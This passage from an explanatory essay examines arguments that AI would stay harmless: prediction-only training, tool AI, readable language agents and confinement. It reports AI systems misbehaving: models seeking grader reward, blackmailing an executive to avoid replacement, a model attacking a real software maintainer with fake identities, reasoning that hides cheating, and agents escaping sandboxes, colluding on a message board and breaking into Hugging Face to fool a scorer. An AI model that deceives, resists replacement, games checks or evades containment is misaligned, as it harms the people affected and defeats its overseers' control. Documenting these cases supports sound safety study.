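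Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its expected score, E[R(y)], where y is a whole answer or series of actions that the model produced. The score depends on what the model does, whereas the next word of an old book stays the same whatever the model predicts. Training can therefore reinforce any behavior that leads to a high score, so the best reason for expecting a language model to have no goals no longer applies.

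Piper makes this point with GPT-2, a small predictor from 2019. Asked who was president in 1880, it treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued with invented details about a politician's career instead of answering. Current chatbots answer such questions because later training taught them to follow instructions and to prefer answers that people approve of. Piper concludes that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from this later training. That goes too far, since GPT-2 was weak even as a predictor, and GPT-3 could already answer many questions if first given a few examples.

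One of Piper's readers objected that "all LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader added that later training only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all of a model's information comes from the first stage. The reader is right about the form of the output, since a chatbot still produces a probability for each possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate how likely a token is to come next in human writing, because they also reflect which tokens led to high scores.

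Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) goes further and argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" would be misleading even for a model that had only ever learned to predict. The phrase describes how the model was trained, and the resulting model may work quite differently. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander also cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its place in the line using spiral curves in six dimensions that rotate against each other, a method nobody would have guessed from the phrase.

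Alexander mostly defends the view that models think and says little about goals, but one of the examples is relevant to them. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy uses a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to pursue something incompatible with reproducing. If training likewise does not determine what a system ends up pursuing, then training it only to predict text cannot establish that it has no goals. The analogy doesn't show that any language model has goals, which would require looking at how models behave.

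### A test for one particular goal

The clearest experiment concerns the goal of pleasing the grader, which one might expect reinforcement learning to produce. This goal is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model follows what a grader rewards or what its company's leaders prefer. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave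 both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The measure is the difference between the two copies' rates of promise-breaking:

gap = (rate if the grader rewards finishing) − (rate if the grader rewards honesty)

A model that follows the company's leaders should have a negative gap, because it will keep its promise more often when the leaders are the ones who prefer honesty. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

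The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without any safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the grader rewarded finishing and 24 percent when it rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. The later version did so 87 and 9 percent of the time, a gap of 78 points. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

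Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average during the run, though the amount varied by test. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders. To check the method, they trained other models to please a party chosen in advance, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

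These results concern intermediate versions of an old model, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in ways unrelated to graders. The team's definition of reward-seeking is also broad, covering any model whose conduct depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, by the end of the run the model would keep or break a promise depending on which it believed would score well, and that is hard to describe as only predicting text.

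### From predictions to actions

A model that outputs only text can still act if someone connects it to a scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. Piper gives a homely example. Needing a copy of GPT-2 for the article, Piper asked Claude to install one, and had it within five minutes. Nothing about the model has to change for this to work, so the same sentence can be a line of dialogue in one setting and an action in another. (The next section deals with the related hope that AI would remain a tool and leave the acting to people.)

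In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in such a scaffold. In one experiment, a model handled the email of an invented company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

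A year later, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI was measuring how well several models could attack a simulated network, and had left their internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

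In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The institute concluded that the model did all this to complete the task it had been given. Nobody had told it either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, but the model also overstepped them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

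Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

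With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

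To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in at most 1 percent of runs. Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its results were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models, which had low figures, suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment.

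### What can be said for the argument

All of these failures involved models that had been trained to do more than predict text, so the additional training may be the cause. The o3 results support this, because the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, although they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

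A model trained only on prediction might therefore be safer. None of these experiments included such a model, so they can't confirm this or rule it out. The main reason to believe it is still the mathematical argument that prediction training gives a model nothing to gain by influencing the world. Some researchers doubt that this is enough. A predictor has to choose what to work out and what to remember, and a very capable one might make those choices by planning ahead, which could be a first step towards having goals. This is speculative, and nobody has shown it happening. Scientist AI, a proposal covered in a later section, relies on a more careful version of the same hope.

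Another possible explanation is that a misbehaving model is only playing a character. This probably describes the Bing chatbot best, since its moods followed its users' prompting, but it fits the later cases less well. A character in a story should behave differently when the story changes, but in the AISI replays Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers rewrote the situation to make the victim plainly real. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if the model were playing along with an obvious fiction.

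Neither result settles whether the models had goals or were only writing characters, since both rely on what the models wrote about themselves, and a model could write a determined character too. The answer would matter to a developer, who might fix a bad character by changing the text that evokes it but would have to change the training to remove a goal. The maintainer of the software project faced the same malicious code and fake identities either way.

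The coverage premise, that a model without goals of its own could not do the harm that goals lead to, failed first. It was already wrong in 2020, when GPT-3 could write the plans of characters who had goals and anyone could have carried out those plans. The structure premise failed next, at the latest when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the models most people use have since been trained on more than prediction. The exclusion premise, that prediction training by itself produces no goals, has not been refuted. But it now applies only to models that few people use, and even those could do harm if someone connected them to a scaffold and prompted them to continue the story of a person with bad intentions.

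## The argument that AI would stay a tool and leave acting to people

If a model needs a scaffold to turn its text into actions, one could leave the scaffold out. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2012, long before language models were good enough for anyone to try it. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied how to keep an AI with its own goals from harming people. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

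His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The program doesn't drive the car, and it has nothing to gain by tricking the driver.

Karnofsky thought the same structure would work for far more capable software. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then reports that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always make the software report the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for instance, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it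 could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could also run as a tool, and wrote that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

### The program Karnofsky had in mind

He had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a phone call, which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had joined, and the emails that followed. In one email Karnofsky sketched the program in code. In mathematical notation, it finds

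a* = the action a in 𝒜 that maximizes U(f(a, D))

and then prints a*. Here D is a fixed set of data, 𝒜 is a fixed list of possible actions, f predicts what would happen if someone took action a, and U scores the outcome by what the user asked for. No line of the program collects more data, rewrites the program or affects anything outside the computer. If more data would help, the program can recommend that someone collect it.

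The argument claims first that an AGI that only reports is much safer than one that acts, and second that people would build AGI that only reports and keep it that way. Karnofsky stated the assumption behind the second claim in 2011. He wrote that software stays a tool "until and unless humans decide to hook it up to an acting agent", and that people don't do this until they are very confident it is safe.

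He told Tallinn that a tool would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, because it would help that user get whatever they wanted. The tool structure was supposed to rule out only an AI that takes harmful actions or deceives people of its own accord. He also distinguished his tool from a question-answering AI that has goals and is kept in a box, which the next section covers.

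Tallinn's main objection was that someone could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program. Such a program might repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he didn't expect sensible people to do it. Tallinn saw a less than 10 percent chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to create an agent, because so many things had to go right at once.

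### Whether a tool would be safer

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded to the 2012 critique by arguing that the program looks simple only because short names hide its hardest parts. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and no planner could check every possible action in the world. The program would have to search selectively, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. The critique also didn't explain how the program would understand the user's wishes, predict consequences, or explain a plan to a person.

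Karnofsky had suggested copying the human method of prediction and running it on faster hardware. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to find a way to solve any position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new algorithms and running them on a computer cluster. He argued that a planner better than people at such problems would also have to do original research and write its own code. It would therefore contain most of what makes an agent hard to build safely, and the same specialists would have to work on it.

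This matters most for safety when the program has to explain its plan. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess program Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may have no way to check that it will. Requiring plans that people can understand would make the program choose among explanations according to their effect on the listener, so reporting would become a kind of action. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully reports that the disease is fatal, having predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

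Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration and did not claim that any particular failure was certain. His reply shows that limiting an AI to making suggestions isn't enough to rule out deception. It doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent made from the same parts, and Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design.

Karnofsky later gave a better reason to expect deception, though in 2012 he had written that there was no reason to expect a tool's reports to mislead. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on his blog Cold Takes, considers an AI that only answers questions and learns from a person's ratings. The person will sometimes mistakenly rate a true answer as bad and a false one as good. An AI that answers honestly loses points on those questions. An AI that says what the person will believe is correct does better on them and just as well on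 the rest, so training favours it.

This argument concerns a tool in exactly the 2012 sense. The exclusion premise assumed that programmers write the reporting step by hand, as they do for Google Maps. In a language model, no programmer writes that step, and training on people's approval shapes the report.

A tool can also do harm without any deception. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even Google Maps affects the world, because millions of drivers follow its advice. If it sends too many of them down the same side street, everyone's journey can get longer. The legal research products described earlier are also tools, and they can mislead a lawyer who doesn't check their answers. So the coverage premise, that harm requires the AI itself to act, is false for many ordinary harms.

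Still, the first claim has held up better than these objections might suggest. Mythos 5 could attack a real software project only because it could run commands and use the internet. If it had only been able to print its plan, someone would have had to read it and decide to carry it out, which is a safeguard, though not a reliable one. Scientist AI, a proposal discussed in a later section, is meant to keep this safeguard.

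### Why people might prefer agents

The second claim drew simpler objections. Karnofsky had cited nearly all existing software as evidence that tools were the default. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the small share of software that interacts with them. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for a person's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own. In most of these cases, consulting a person would be more trouble than it was worth.

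Gwern made this into a general economic argument using Amdahl's law. If human approval takes up a share h of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed this way. As the machine improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the reward for removing the person keeps growing.

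People working with an AI may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where each player is a human working with a computer, strong humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's more original argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up or run an experiment. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help, and that learning this doesn't take too many resources. The argument is also only about ability, and an agent that could safely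 behave like a tool might not do so.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds that the tool itself might recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan within their means, those means include the AI, which is unusually capable, so a good plan would probably use it.

Karnofsky came to accept some of this. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also assumed that programmers would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, and newer methods made that look extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. His view also changed as he got to know more AI experts. He had suspected that they were unworried because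 they had something like the tool argument in mind, but he found that they mostly hadn't thought about the question.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, defended the argument more carefully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a particular job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do everything people want from an AGI and improve rapidly, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services.

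The main difference between Drexler's services and Karnofsky's tool is that the services may act, for example by driving a car or running a laboratory. In Drexler's model, safety comes from limiting each job in scope, time and resources, so that the system has no reason to acquire power or to affect what happens after the job ends. Drexler claimed only that people could get the benefits without a more dangerous kind of agent, not that nobody would build one. Yudkowsky's examples of the car and the factory robot don't count against this model, and neither does much of Gwern's economic argument, because the model allows a system to do a limited job without a person.

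Some of this describes 2026 quite well. A programming agent typically receives a task, works on it and stops. But Drexler expected many specialised systems, whereas a few general models now do most of these jobs. The Mythos 5 incident also showed that limiting a system's task does not necessarily limit the methods it uses. A service needs limits on both its task and its methods, and it has to respect them.

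### What happened to the prediction

For a few months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Karnofsky's default picture looked right. The most general AI the public had used answered questions, and any action was up to its users. Then, in the spring of 2023, programmers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step and carried it out. They worked badly, but both were more or less the master program that Tallinn had described.

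In April 2023, West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked readers to judge who had been right, and did not offer a score. JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was clearly heading towards agents and that only coordination could prevent this. On the post's LessWrong copy, one reader credited Karnofsky with foreseeing generative AI so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

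Kokotajlo also said he would admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without a person, unless this was because people had agreed to slow down. It took much less than five years to settle this. Companies now sell agents that write, run and correct software for long stretches, and Addison's description no longer fits. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the change happened because users want agents, so building them makes business sense.

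Usage figures show how people come to let AI act on its own. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for approval before it takes an action or proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Across its wider business traffic, Anthropic estimated that a person was still involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions agents took through software, and that only 0.8 percent looked irreversible.

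The approval setting is the separation that Karnofsky described. The model works out a command, and other software either displays it or runs it. He was right that programmers could separate the two steps, even in a kind of AI that hardly anyone foresaw in 2012. But software that only displays commands can easily be made to run them, in this case by changing a setting.

The environment premise, as Karnofsky had stated it, therefore failed. People connected AI to the means of action well before they were very confident that this was safe. OpenAI was already selling agents when it described rigorous safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026. Karnofsky's later essay is much less optimistic than his emails to Tallinn. In it he writes that if people can build more powerful systems than they already have, we should assume that "someone eventually will". He has since joined Anthropic, according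 to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

### Agents whose plans people can read

Once AI agents had arrived, some people argued that those built on language models were safer than the kind earlier writers had feared. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed case in 2023. They defined a language agent as a language model combined with files that record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. The surrounding program feeds these files to the model, which writes a plan, and the agent acts on it. Their main example was a simulated town of such agents, where an agent named Sam Moore decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for votes.

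They argued that this design helps with three old problems. An earlier AI meant to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent, in their view, can be given the instruction in English, and the model has enough common sense to interpret it correctly. Other systems that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys after they had more than enough, whereas a language agent can work out that a spare key is useless. And because a language agent's plans are in English, a person or another program can read them and stop a dangerous one.

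Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimated how much this reduces the risk that people permanently lose control of an AGI. They started with estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for four steps towards such a catastrophe, each assuming the ones before it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The estimate multiplies the probabilities that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems seek power, that they succeed, and that this is a catastrophe. The philosophers cut the first probability from 0.4 to 0.04, the second from 0.65 to 0.325, and the third from 0.4 to 0.04. With the fourth at 0.95, the result is about 0.05 percent. When they made smaller cuts, they got 1.9 percent.

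All the cuts to the risk estimate depend largely on the assumption that the agent's written goals and plans are the ones that drive it, so if that assumption is false, the cuts mostly fail together. Suppose we are 90 percent sure of the assumption, and would return to Carlsmith's figure of 10 percent if it were false. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 1 percent, which is about 20 times the lower estimate of 0.05 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10 percent chance that the written goals and plans are misleading.

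Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes chose an answer because of a bias in the prompt, then wrote out reasoning that never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered this result but were not much troubled, because they thought language agents would not receive biased prompts and they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But agents read web pages, emails and other people's code, and nobody can guarantee that this material is free of bias.

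Newer models had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

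These models are now old, and the test was a hard one for the readable-agent claim because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A model is more likely to need written reasoning for a long or complicated plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too difficult for a model to do without written reasoning, the model struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor. The o3 experiments in the previous section also support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because the model often wrote that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

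Developers can lose this advantage through training, though. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating reduced the cheating at first. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

The design of language agents has also changed since 2023, so the structure premise no longer describes the agents that people use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the language model inside an agent could hardly pursue a secret goal, because nobody would tell it that its words controlled an agent. They recommended language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Developers now usually train the model inside a language agent by reinforcement learning on the tasks that agents do, and they tell it in the instructions which actions it can take.

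The Mythos 5 replays support only part of the claim. The model's written record clearly showed the attack on the software project, so someone reading it as the model worked could have stopped the attack. The model's stated reason, that the maintainer was simulated, was much less informative, because the attack continued when the replays removed that reason.

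## The argument that a confined AI cannot act outside its boundary

Karnofsky hoped to build an AI with nothing to gain by causing harm. Confinement instead accepts that an AI might try to cause harm, and relies on a barrier to keep it from affecting anything outside a set boundary or passing information across it. Engineers were working on how to confine programs long before any AI was capable enough to need it.

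In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, has to read its user's income, which the user doesn't want the program's author to learn. Engineers already knew how to stop such a program from opening files it wasn't allowed to read, but Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on the data it was allowed to read. Such a leak is hard to notice because the program still gives correct answers.

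The note describes three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its author can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, exist for another purpose, but the amount billed could encode a few bits of the user's data. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, one program can slightly vary how busy the computer is, and another can observe the difference. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to get the message through. Such channels can be very slow, but at one bit per second, a program could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes.

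Total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, would prevent leaks. Lampson considered it quite impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. His weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it to block every channel. But Lampson saw little prospect of a "rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system.

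An engineer can block every channel on a list and still not know whether the program is confined, because the list may be incomplete. Before 2018, for instance, hardly anyone's list included the traces that speculative execution leaves in a processor's cache.

Lampson nevertheless argued that confinement was possible. The customer would decide in advance everything that outsiders could observe, including the bill and the load on the machine, and the operating system would enforce that decision. If enforcement took too many resources, the customer could accept a leak but limit its speed. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

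### An AI that only answers questions

Lampson wanted to protect a customer's data from a program's author, but some writers on AI proposed confinement to keep everyone safe from the program itself. Their proposal was a superintelligent system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. According to the argument, such a system running on a sealed computer can affect the world only through its answers, and people can decide what to do with those.

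Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". They considered both the physical security of the box and the people outside it. An oracle might manipulate the person reading its answers, and some questions might be unsafe to ask. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

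Lampson's remedy, in which the customer works out a fair bill in advance, doesn't help with manipulation by an oracle, because anyone who could work out the oracle's answers in advance would not need it. Even a perfectly confined oracle can therefore affect the world outside its box, since the person who reads its answers may act on them.

Early writing on boxed AI was mostly about whether the confinement would work, and much less about whether the AI's owners would want to maintain it.

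### Connecting models to the internet

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Other developers added similar features under the economic pressure towards agents described in the previous section. In a 2025 talk at a conference run by AI Engineer, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said that letting a model write and run code makes an application simpler, but also gives the model a powerful capability that can backfire if its permissions are too broad.

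For these products, the argument failed because its premise that the AI runs in a sealed environment was false. The developers had decided that a connected model was more useful, so the AI did not need to escape.

The UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project was similar, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, the institute wanted conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could and could not use the open internet. The boundary was only a limit on what the agents were permitted to do, so they could cross it without defeating any technical barrier.

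### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got past a boundary the company intended to enforce. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models exploit software flaws. In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". The only network access was to an internal service for installing software.

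OpenAI published that description after the failure, so this is a weaker case than one with an earlier public promise. But the company had clearly relied on the isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that staff had tested and validated the sandbox and ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards used in public products.

The agents reached the internet and, from 10 July, used it to attack Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, though no person had told them to. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

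OpenAI invited two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

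Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, that the models were trying to cheat on the test. They were, but Wijk and colleagues found that stealing answers was not the main aim. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, and many tasks were impossible to solve that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI later explained that its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

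The test's difficulty seems to have mattered a lot. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

The three researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and agreed to let the company redact non-public information. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had pointed out. Their account of the agents' motives relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead, but the agents' work on fooling the scorer also supports that account.

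OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found that its own agents were responsible.

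Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access during training. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

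OpenAI correctly described the sandbox as having only one permitted connection. The exclusion premise was false, because the isolation also depended on the software at the other end of that connection having no serious unknown flaws. That software was part of the trusted base, and testing the sandbox had not shown that the software could be trusted.

### The pause in September

OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes and network access. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. On 20 September, another agent reached the internet.

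An OpenAI agent was training on a task that involved searching the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote afterwards that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitors would detect any successful attempt to do so.

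Because of a configuration error, the network was not closed in the way the safety case described, so the first assumption was wrong and the structure premise failed. The second assumption held, since OpenAI's monitors detected the access. The company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. This was a large improvement on the week-long delay in July, but the agent had still reached the internet only two months after a break-in that had warned the whole company.

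### What OpenAI changed

By late September, OpenAI was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, it decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

In November OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. Monitors track everything that frontier research models do, and OpenAI regularly has teams of its own models try to escape from the sandboxes. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Models and their safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by employees,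 and another before public release.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the system itself fails. The total time a model can go on misbehaving is therefore

time to detect + time to decide + 35 seconds.

OpenAI took about eight days to detect the intrusion that began on 11 July, so a faster switch alone would have made almost no difference. The automatic pause is more valuable because no one has to spend time deciding whether to use it. Since August, OpenAI's rule for other severe alerts has been that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

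California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general said were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

### Whether the idea or the construction was at fault

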